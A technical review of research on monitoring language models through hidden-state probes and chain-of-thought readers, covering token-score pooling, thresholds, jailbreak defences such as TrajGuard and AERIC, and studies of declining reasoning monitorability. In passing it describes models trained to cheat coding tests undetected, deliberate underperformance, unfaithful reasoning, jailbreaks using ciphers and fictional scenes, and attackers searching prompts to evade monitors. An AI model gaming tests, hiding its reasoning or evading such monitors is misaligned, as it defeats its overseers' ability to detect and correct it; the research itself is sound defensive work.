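Two experiments on factual questions seem to disagree about whether a probe should run before the answer or later. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They fitted separate probes at the end of the prompt (position 0) and at each of the next four positions to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong.

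| Model | AUROC at position 0 | AUROC at position 4 | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Probes did better at position 0 in three of the four models above 1 billion parameters, while the three smaller models showed no significant difference. The evidence for an early peak is thin. Roy and colleagues write that the result for Pythia-1.4B survives a correction for multiple tests, but with seven tests that correction requires a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and none of the seven is that low. The peak may also not be at position 0, because they report a best AUROC of 0.671 across the five positions for Qwen2.5-7B, higher than its AUROC at either end.

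Roy and colleagues compared the probes with a simpler confidence score, the probability each model assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length. In every model with 410 million parameters or more, this score beat the best probe. The margin was 0.02 to 0.10 in the paper's table of results, though the abstract puts the largest gap at 0.157. They conclude that the probe's real advantage is its timing, since the confidence score needs a finished answer.

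That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the model's probabilities for the first token are available at the same time as a probe's score at position 0. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the strongest sign of uncertainty appeared at the first token of a false statement. For short trivia answers, uncertainty about the first token would be a natural alternative to the probe, but Roy and colleagues did not test it separately.

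The probe could flag errors, but shifting a model's hidden state along the direction the probe had found corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models. Other interventions might work.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that their detector performed better when it had more of the answer to read. The detector is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every token so far at one middle layer, so it isn't strictly an endpoint probe. They trained it on questions with complete answers from Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on partial answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that often need multi-step reasoning. Its AUROC rose steadily as it received more of the answer, gaining 0.049 between 5% and 100% of the tokens.

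The detector was fairly good even without the answer. A version that read only the question scored 0.822 on MMLU-Pro, although Ashok and May's probe had been close to chance at predicting wrong multiple-choice answers. On TriviaQA, that version scored 0.873, and the version that also read the answer scored 0.940.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Each of Roy and colleagues' probes takes only one hidden state as input, and the state at position 4 may no longer hold the evidence from position 0 in a form a linear probe can use. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector keeps every earlier state, so new tokens add to the evidence without replacing it.

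The tasks also differ. A trivia answer may be only a token or two long, so by position 4 the model may already have finished it and be generating the text that follows. In a multi-step answer, most of the reasoning comes after the first 5%.

Data quality probably also matters. Bhatnagar and colleagues had about 31,000 labelled TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o judged whether each was correct. Roy and colleagues had 500 and required an exact match after minor clean-up, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. For the same model and dataset, Roy and colleagues' probe reached only 0.630 before generation, compared with 0.873 for Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector. A difference of 0.03 between two positions is hard to interpret when the probes are this weak.

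Bhatnagar and colleagues may have somewhat overestimated the rise, however, because they trained the detector on complete answers and tested it on fragments. A detector trained on fragments might do better early in an answer.

The last response token isn't always the best place for a probe either. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports higher average AUROCs at the end of the first sentence than at the end of the whole response. The proposed reason is that models often state their answer in the first sentence, and earlier work found the strongest signal at the answer tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) studied how hidden states represent meaning and found the information spread across the generated text. The best position seems to depend on where the model puts its answer, and a probe at a fixed position can't adjust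 to that.

### A short passage in a long text

A probe at a fixed position can also miss evidence that takes up only a short passage in a long document. In a controlled test in *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) cut documents to 2,048 tokens, inserted a passage with personal data into about half of them, and trained three probes on the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B to detect it. On 100 test documents, the probe that received a single vector was right 72% of the time, while the two that could use every position were right every time.

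One of the two, MultiMax, has ten scorers that each score every token, and it adds up the highest score from each. When Doda used the maximum, it flagged every benign prompt, but that probe was trained only on last tokens. MultiMax also uses the maximum during training, so it learns to give harmless tokens low scores.

The other is Zhang and colleagues' own method, Speculative Probing. Some models have a small extra layer that drafts upcoming tokens to speed up generation. The method places a learned vector after the text and runs that layer on the vector. The layer can draw on all the earlier tokens, and a linear classifier turns its output into a score.

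This experiment may not test the last token. Zhang and colleagues call the weakest probe a last-token probe, but they also describe its input as the average of the document's hidden states. If the input was the average, the probe was weak because averaging diluted the relevant passage, since 50 tokens make up only 2.4% of a 2,048-token document.

The other four tasks are a better test because on those tasks the simplest probe reads the last token. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3.5-9B, with Speculative Probing using one learned vector.

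| Task | Last-token probe | MultiMax | Speculative Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request contradicts the system's instructions | 80.2% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 76.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Reasoning repeats itself | 89.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Prompt is unsafe | 74.1% | 80.5% | 76.2% |

A probe on the last token was enough to detect repetition, where the differences are too small to matter with 200 test cases. It did much worse at detecting contradictory instructions, perhaps because it has to compare two separate passages and the last hidden state may not preserve the details of both.

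Access to every token did not always help on prompts from an unfamiliar source, which a monitor in use would have to handle all the time. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect unsafe prompts, then tested them on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. The last-token probe fell from 74.1% to 69.0%, and MultiMax lost its lead, falling from 80.5% to the same 69.0%. A version of Speculative Probing with two learned vectors scored 78.2% on the original data and 79.0% on the new data.

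## How does a monitor follow hidden states during generation?

A probe that runs at every decoding step doesn't depend on someone choosing the right position in advance. But it produces a score for every token, and the monitor has to turn that series into a decision. Most designs repeat the same five steps for each token:

1. Take the hidden state h_t that the model has just computed for token t, at one layer or several.
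2. Score it, for example with a linear probe, s_t = sigmoid(w·h_t + b).
3. Combine s_t with the earlier scores into a running score m_t.
4. Compare m_t with a threshold.
5. If m_t is above the threshold, stop the response, discard any text the application has held back, or send the case to a larger classifier. Otherwise, let the model continue.

Running the probe takes very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The difficult parts are combining the scores, setting the threshold, and training a probe whose score is meaningful at every token.

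### Combining the scores

The five most common rules for step 3 are:

| Rule | Running score after token t |
|---|---|
| Mean | m_t = (s_1 + … + s_t) / t |
| Maximum | m_t = max(s_1, …, s_t) |
| Rolling mean over M tokens | m_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−M+1)) / M |
| Exponential moving average | m_t = λ·s_t + (1 − λ)·m_(t−1) |
| Attention pooling | m_t = a_1·s_1 + … + a_t·s_t, where a_i = exp(q·h_i) / (exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_t)) |

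An exponential moving average gives older scores gradually less weight. With λ = 0.3, the current token's score has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Attention pooling gives more weight to tokens whose hidden states align with q, a vector learned in training.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a ten-token harmful response gets the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A benign response of the same length gets 0.9 at one token in the middle and 0.1 at the other nine.

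| Rule | Harmful response | Benign response |
|---|---|---|
| Last score only | 0.10, missed | 0.10, no alarm |
| Mean of the whole response | 0.37, missed | 0.18, no alarm |
| Maximum | 0.90, alarm at token 5 | 0.90, false alarm |
| Rolling mean over 3 tokens | Peak 0.83, alarm at token 6 | Peak 0.37, no alarm |
| Exponential moving average, λ = 0.5 | Peak 0.75, alarm at token 6 | Peak 0.50, no alarm |
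| Exponential moving average, λ = 0.3 | Peak 0.598, missed | Peak 0.34, no alarm |

The maximum reacts first, but a single odd token can trigger it. The rolling mean reaches 0.63 one token later and is not triggered by the spike. The last two rows differ only in λ, yet one detects the harmful response and the other just misses it, so an operator has to choose the smoothing and the threshold together. The result of attention pooling depends on the learned vector. If tokens 5 to 7 each got a weight of 0.25 and the other seven shared the rest, the final score would be 0.67.

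Another option is a persistence rule, which flags a response only after several high scores in a row. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two. A rule requiring three would flag the harmful response at token 7.

The best rule for combining token scores depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. The maximum or a short window suits a dangerous passage, which may be brief, while the mean suits a property of the whole response. *SingProbe Technical Report* uses both the maximum and the mean in one monitor. The response's safety score is the maximum over its tokens, since one unsafe passage is enough to make the response unsafe. The score for the user's intent is the mean, which makes sense because the prompt settles the intent before the response begins.

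A monitor can also pool the hidden states first and score the result. For a linear probe, averaging the states before scoring gives the same number before the sigmoid as averaging the scores, because w·(average of h) + b equals the average of w·h + b. The order matters if the monitor takes the maximum instead of the average, or if the probe has more than one layer.

### Setting the threshold for whole responses

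The chance of a false alarm is much higher over a whole response than over the ten or twenty readings in Gao's calculation. If token scores were independent, a monitor with a per-token false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise at least one alarm in 63% of safe 1,000-token responses (1 − 0.999^1000). Keeping that share to 1% would require a per-token rate of about 1 in 100,000.

Real token scores are correlated, so no simple formula gives the true false-positive rate. The operator has to measure it on whole responses, as De Negri and colleagues did. For example, the operator can run the monitor on 10,000 safe responses and record the highest running score in each. A threshold between the 100th and 101st highest of these peaks gives a false-positive rate of 1% on that sample. At a target rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only about ten responses, so the operator needs a much larger sample to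 set it reliably.

The safe responses should also resemble real traffic in length and subject. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, their probe still flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. *AERIC* allows alarms on up to 10% of safe examples, a rate 100 times as high, so the share of harmful responses each monitor catches can't be compared directly.

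### Learning token scores from response labels

A monitor needs a sensible score at every token, but most training data has only one label per response. The simplest approach is to give every token the response's label and average the losses. If p_t is the probe's predicted probability of harm at token t, the loss ℓ_t is −log p_t in a harmful response and −log(1 − p_t) in a safe one, and training minimises

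L = (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n) / n

In the pesticide answer, this treats the first 179 tokens as harmful, although the dangerous part begins at token 180. Other answers in the training data may start the same way and stay safe. If half of the answers that share a harmless opening later turn harmful, the prediction that minimises the loss on that opening is 0.5. The probe therefore learns to give higher harm scores to any opening that sometimes leads to harm, and a monitor that acts on single tokens will raise false alarms on those openings.

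Cunningham and colleagues changed this in two ways. First, they average the probe's logits, the numbers before the sigmoid, over a window of 16 tokens during training, so that one token with an odd hidden state can't determine the result. Second, they weight each position's loss by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

L = w_1·ℓ_1 + … + w_n·ℓ_n, where w_t = exp(z_t / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_n / T))

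Here z_t is the smoothed logit at position t, and ℓ_t now uses the smoothed prediction. The temperature T, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how much weight goes to the highest logits. The sum actually starts at the 16th token, where the first full window ends.

Suppose a response has three positions with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 3. The third position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the response is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.05 under uniform averaging, so training barely penalises the probe for rating the harmless opening as harmless. If the response is safe, the high score is a mistake, and the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with 1.05 under uniform averaging. This heavy penalty suits a streaming monitor because one false alarm can block the rest of the response.

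The probe can't avoid the loss by giving every token in a harmful response a low score. The weights always add up to 1, so if all the logits are equally low, every position gets the same weight and the loss is large. Cunningham and colleagues also explain that the weights depend on the logit rather than its absolute value because otherwise a confident "harmless" score in the opening would get a large weight, and the original problem would return.

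Researchers tested two changes, smoothing and weighting, on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. A probe on all of the model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse. When the probe is in use, the researchers replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try this average during training.

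The Sing Team saw a weakness in the weighting. At the start of training, the probe's scores are nearly random, but the weights already depend on them. If one harmless token happens to have a logit of 2 and another has −2, the first gets about 55 times the weight, and the probe may learn from an accident. SingProbe therefore begins with almost uniform weights and sharpens them as the probe's predictions spread out. The weight of each token is proportional to

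exp(β·p_t / T), where β = min(1, spread / c)

The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities across the training batch, and c is a constant. For example, with T = 0.1 and c = 0.2, a spread of 0.02 early on makes β 0.1, and a token with a predicted probability of 0.54 gets only 8% more weight than one at 0.46. Once the spread reaches 0.2, β is 1, and a token at 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at 0.1.

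The Sing Team also points out that each token's weight depends on how it scores relative to the other tokens in the same response. A harmless opening gets less weight in a harmful response, where later tokens score higher, than in a safe response, where they don't. The probe therefore learns how to score such openings mainly from the safe responses.

The Sing Team compared the objectives by training probes with the same design on the same data and base model. The F1 scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and the AUROCs are averages over three streaming datasets, two of which the team built.

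| Training objective | F1 on responses | AUROC for responses | AUROC for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | 85.4 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Weighting of *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 86.5 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| SingProbe's adaptive weighting | 87.3 | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Weighting helps the probe locate the harm, raising token AUROC by 0.025. The evidence for the adaptive version is weaker. It adds 0.8 points of F1, but its token AUROC is the same to three decimal places, so the noisy start seems to have little lasting effect. All three probes flagged the same share, about 0.01%, of responses to ordinary maths, coding and general questions.

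A monitor that scores whole responses well doesn't necessarily score individual tokens well. The Sing Team also retrained Kelp, a monitor from Alibaba Group, on the same data. Kelp had the highest response AUROC, 0.991, but its token AUROC was 0.919, lower than that of uniform averaging.

### Probe trajectories in reasoning models

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* compares pooling rules on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The monitor reads the prompt and the chain of thought and predicts whether the final answer will be harmful. WildGuard, a text guard, labels each answer.

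The probe reads between 12 and 14 layers. At each one, a small neural network φ turns every token's hidden state into 256 features. For maximum pooling, the monitor keeps the highest value that each feature has reached so far, and a linear classifier turns these values into a score:

u_t = max(φ(h_1), …, φ(h_t)), taken separately for each feature, and score_t = w·u_t + b

Another learned layer combines the scores from the different layers into one probability. Each feature's maximum can only rise, but the score can fall because some features have negative weights. With two features and weights of 2 and −3, a change in the maxima from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) lowers the score from 2 to 0.5. The score can therefore fall again after a suspicious start, which would be impossible if the monitor used a running maximum of the scores.

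Reading only the latest token gave an unstable score, which changed by an average of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale from one token to the next. A running mean becomes too slow to respond, since at token 1,000 a new score can move it by at most 0.001.

Across all seven models and four kinds of training data, mean and maximum pooling reached AUROCs between 0.785 and 0.974. The last-token probe did worse than both in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its average AUROC was 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling. The next table gives averages over the seven models for two kinds of training data.

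| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled conversations inside a fixed template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| The model's own reasoning and answers | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

Part of the last-token probe's weakness probably comes from a mismatch between its training and test data. The probe was trained on hidden states at the end of a template that always closes with the words "The above content is", but it was tested on the prompt and reasoning of a real response. When the training data came from the model itself, the gap between the last token and the maximum roughly halved but was still about 0.1, so pooling helps even when the data match. The choice between the mean and the maximum mattered much less.

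The researchers also tested whether the shape of the whole series of pooled scores helps predict the outcome beyond the final score alone. They recorded the pooled score at every token and summarised the series with features from six groups. Some features describe its level, such as the average and the final score divided by the highest. Others describe movement, such as the largest fall from a peak, the longest run above 0.7, and how often the series crosses its own mean. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicts the outcome from these features.

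Across 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, the trajectory classifier helped most where the pooled score was weak. In the 34 combinations where the pooled score's AUROC was below 0.70, trajectory features raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. They added little or nothing on ToxicChat, where the pooled score was already strong.

These gains overstate the value of the trajectory's shape. Some of the weak probes ranked responses backwards. The one for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307 on the Aegis dataset, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802, but it was trained on labelled answers from the model itself, while the underlying probe was trained only on templates. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the final pooled score would be a fairer comparison. The most useful features for harmful answers described where the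 trajectory ended up, including its final value, and performance stopped improving after two of the six feature groups.

The shape of the score's trajectory helped more in detecting maths errors, where the most useful features measured how much the score fluctuated. When the researchers held out one topic at a time from the MATH dataset for testing, trajectory features raised the AUROC by 0.063 on average and helped in 38 of 49 cases. But for five of the seven models, a classifier trained on one maths dataset and tested on another did no better than the pooled score.

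The hardest cases to catch by reading the chain of thought are those where it looks safe but the answer is harmful. In one example, a model planned to suggest only harmless pranks and then suggested faking an emergency. The pooled score and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of these cases at a 5% false-positive rate, with no significant difference between them. Hidden states therefore carry some warning of the harmful answer, but both methods still miss most of these cases.

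The probes also have 46 to 86 million parameters, far more than a linear probe. The experiments covered only harmful answers and maths errors, and any labelling errors by WildGuard became part of the ground truth.

### TrajGuard: drift towards harmful requests

A monitor can also measure where the hidden state is heading without training a classifier at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, collected hidden states for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, chose the eight layers where jailbreaks stood out most, and recorded the centre and spread of each group. During generation, the risk at a layer is

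r_t = d_benign − d_harmful

where each d is the squared distance from the current hidden state to a group's centre, measured relative to the group's spread. If hidden states had only one dimension, with the benign centre at 0, the harmful centre at 4 and a spread of 1 in both groups, a state at 1 would have a risk of 1 − 9 = −8. A state at 3 would have a risk of 9 − 1 = 8.

The monitor averages this risk over the last eight tokens after dropping extreme values, averages the result across layers, and applies an exponential moving average to get a running score. If the score stays at or above the threshold for three consecutive steps, generation pauses. A judge, by default the monitored model itself with a special prompt, then reads the user's prompt and the response so far. If the judge finds the text unsafe, the response ends; otherwise, the running score resets and generation continues.

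Liu and colleagues chose this design after comparing jailbreak prompts with the responses they produced. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden state was often close to those of benign requests. It moved towards the malicious group as the model began to give instructions. This shift happened immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

In tests with 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 52–75% to 2–10%. Qwen3Guard, a text guard that checked only the prompts, reduced it to 7–9% and did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B. These results therefore don't show that following the response works better than reading the prompt.

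The drift score by itself would be a poor monitor. Without the judge, it raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. A judge that checked every 40 tokens also added 1.0 point, but it delayed each response by 750 milliseconds, compared with the full system's 190. Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the periodic judge would have stopped, so the drift score's proven benefit is fewer calls to the judge.

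The judge also causes some of the misses. Two of the hardest attacks use ciphers and nested fictional scenes. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on such attacks, the success rate of the fictional scenes against Vicuna-7B fell from 16% to 0%. The drift score must therefore have flagged those attacks, and the original judge had let them pass.

The benign and malicious centres come from one collection of instructions and may need replacing in a specialised field such as medicine. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker with full access to the model and monitor could search for prompts that keep the hidden state away from the malicious group.

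### AERIC: a forecast of coming harm

*AERIC* is designed to predict harm before it appears in the text. Its first component, the hazard score f_t, is trained on responses in FineHarm, where labels mark the token o at which the harm begins. Token t is a positive example if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, meaning that the harm begins at that token or within the next H tokens. All other tokens are negative. With H = 20, tokens 160 to 180 of the pesticide answer would be positive.

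A second component, c_t, looks for evidence that the response is safe, for example because it calms someone down or sets limits. This should prevent alarms on emotional but appropriate answers. The third, r_t, compares the current hidden state with a stored summary of the prompt. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, and its loss is

max(0, 1 − r_unsafe + r_safe)

which is zero only when the unsafe response scores at least 1 higher than the safe one. The monitor combines the three scores and smooths the result:

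g_t = f_t − α·c_t + β·r_t, and m_t = 0.3·g_t + 0.7·m_(t−1)

Each of the three components is a linear classifier on the same 128 numbers derived from the hidden state, so together they have 387 learned parameters. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the monitor increased running time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

Two tests used datasets where the harm depends on context and isn't obvious from single words. With hidden states from Qwen3-8B, *AERIC* reached an AUROC of 0.714 on the DiaSafety dialogues, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On Harmful Advice, *AERIC* reached 0.858 and Qwen3Guard-Stream reached 0.822. The two monitors' 95% confidence intervals overlap on both datasets.

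These tests provide little evidence about forecasting, because the score is the moving average at the end of the response. With λ = 0.3, the last ten tokens make up 97% of that average, so in these tests the monitor acts much like an endpoint probe that averages over a short passage. The hazard score also contributes less than the paper's emphasis on anticipation suggests. It reached 0.687 on Harmful Advice alone, and adding the evidence of safety raised this to 0.843.

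Another experiment measured how often the monitor raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of the answer to a harmful request. *AERIC* did so for 64.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers to 320 HarmBench requests, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the threshold for *AERIC* allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe training-source examples, while the guard used its own default rule. The measure also counts every alarm as a success, even if the model refuses the request, so a guard that correctly raises no alarm on refusals would score lower.

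Across two sets of requests and two models, 74% to 93% of the alarms raised within the first 64 tokens came in the first eight. At that point, the monitor may be detecting the harmful request, which still influences the hidden state, more than any change in the answer. Testing whether the monitor can forecast harm would require answers that begin safely and turn harmful later, along with matched answers that stay safe.

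### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a response made of masked tokens and fill it in over a series of denoising steps instead of writing from left to right, so a monitor gets new hidden states at each step rather than at each token. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states over all positions at each step and trained linear probes to detect unsafe prompts. On most of the four models they tested, probes that used every step did better than a probe on the last step.

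They also found that the more steps had scores close to the decision boundary, the more often the probe's final classification was wrong. Their monitor counts these steps and, when there are too many, sends the case to a larger probe that reads only the stretch where they occurred.

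## What do written reasoning and token probabilities add?

Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. A monitor without that access can still use the chain of thought and token probabilities that the model produces as it generates, though a provider may withhold either one.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model. It receives the user's prompt, the reasoning text, and a question, such as whether the monitored model is trying to pass the tests without solving the task. It then returns a verdict or a score. It can run after each new stretch of reasoning, or once, just before the answer begins.

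Reasoning models write intermediate steps in their chain of thought and use them to generate later tokens, while the answer gives only the result. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A judge may overlook them in a long file, but the model may have written in its reasoning that a real solution would take too long and that it would return the stored answers instead.

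The reasoning can also reveal intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that does badly on a test. The model's actions alone don't show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can work only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning and that reasoning bears on what the model does. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards a model for good outputs, so the model learns to write whatever reasoning helps produce them, which may not include what a monitor needs. A model can skip the written steps when a task is easy enough, or write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

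Anwar and colleagues measured how often reasoning affects the answer. They cut chains of thought at successive points, sampled continuations from each point, and checked whether adding a stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 41.9% of the chains from the open model GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one such stretch. The other chains may still help a monitor, since many small steps can add up to a large effect, but a plausible chain of thought doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

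### Text monitors and probes on the same reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared text monitors with probes on open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The additional training that taught these models to reason had weakened their earlier safety training, so they answered some harmful requests and refused others. The monitor had to predict from the reasoning whether the model would answer or refuse.

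Chan and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For the probe, they reduced the last layer's hidden state at the end of the latest sentence to 50 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to them. The table gives F1 scores for the model s1.1-7B on three sets of harmful requests, with safe answers as the class to detect.

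| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier on the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who first saw 100 labelled examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

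Chan and colleagues attribute the text monitors' errors to unfaithful reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions. A model can also discuss a harmful request at length and then refuse it.

The probe's lead is less clear for two of the other models. F1 depends on where a classifier sets its threshold, so Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had a higher F1 than a harmfulness classifier that checked each paragraph (58.0 to 52.4), but a smaller area under the curve (54.2 to 61.1). For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the areas were almost equal. The probe's higher F1 on these two models may come from a better threshold rather than better information. For s1.1-7B, the probe led on both measures.

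The probe could also forecast the outcome before the reasoning ended. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, and Chan and colleagues consider it reliable after about half the reasoning. Probes trained on complete reasoning made better forecasts than probes trained to predict ahead, which suggests that whether the model will refuse is often determined early. Chan and colleagues tested only probes this way, so we can't tell whether a text monitor would do as well partway through. Every prompt was harmful, so the results don't show how often the probe would raise false alarms on ordinary requests.

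### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to change the reasoning instead of the monitor. For each prompt x, they sampled n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and rewarded reasoning that made its own output more likely than the other samples of reasoning did:

r_i = (1 / length of o_i) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log A_i], where A_i = (p(o_i | x, z_1) + … + p(o_i | x, z_n)) / n

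Suppose an output is one token long, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that produced it and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other samples. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 in all four cases, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help anyone predict the output. A penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code.

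They then ran a test similar to Chan and colleagues', using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after this training. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe outcomes and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so the chance level is 50%.

| Monitor | HarmBench | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 60.5% → 70.2% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 61.3% → 66.1% |
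| Qwen3.5-35B, reading the reasoning | 63.8% → 74.6% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 64.5% → 69.8% |
| Linear probe | 71.4% → 80.2% | 74.1% → 77.1% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

After training, the probe still outperformed both text monitors, but its lead over the better one shrank from 4.0–7.6 points to 3.7–5.6 points. On two of the three benchmarks, the better text monitor after training outperformed the probe before training, so in this experiment the model's training mattered about as much as the choice between monitoring text and hidden states. The training also made the model give fewer unsafe answers on HarmBench and StrongReject, so the comparison is imperfect because the monitors were tested on different cases before and after.

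The training did less to make the reasoning affect the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the share of reasoning chains with a passage that affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a change well within the margin of error.

Training can also make a model harder to monitor. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests without alerting a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating solutions and wrongly flagged 2.9% of its other solutions, so an alarm was no evidence of cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating solutions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others.

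Rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning caused a milder loss. An automatic judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. Anwar and colleagues caused the damage themselves in these experiments, so it isn't clear that the method would repair failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

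### The measured decline at the frontier

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models could shape their reasoning on request and found that they mostly could not. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning would also have difficulty keeping incriminating content out of it.

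Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a monitor answers questions about what the model did, and its score combines recall with the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. The results below come from tests in which OpenAI did not encourage the model to avoid detection.

- A monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer.
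- A monitor that read everything also scored lower at most lengths.
- A monitor that read only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, including more chains that were empty or nearly empty. In a few tests, the reasoning was present but didn't reflect what drove the answer. For example, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better in these tests than monitors limited to actions.

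The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested abilities that affect monitoring, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. Without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, however. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI found the reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed and with more unclear phrases. It did not test whether Astra escapes monitors in practice.

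A model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily misbehave more. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a hard task in unrelated text. Monitoring should therefore work best on tasks the model can't do without written reasoning, but AISI's maths result suggests there are fewer of these tasks than before.

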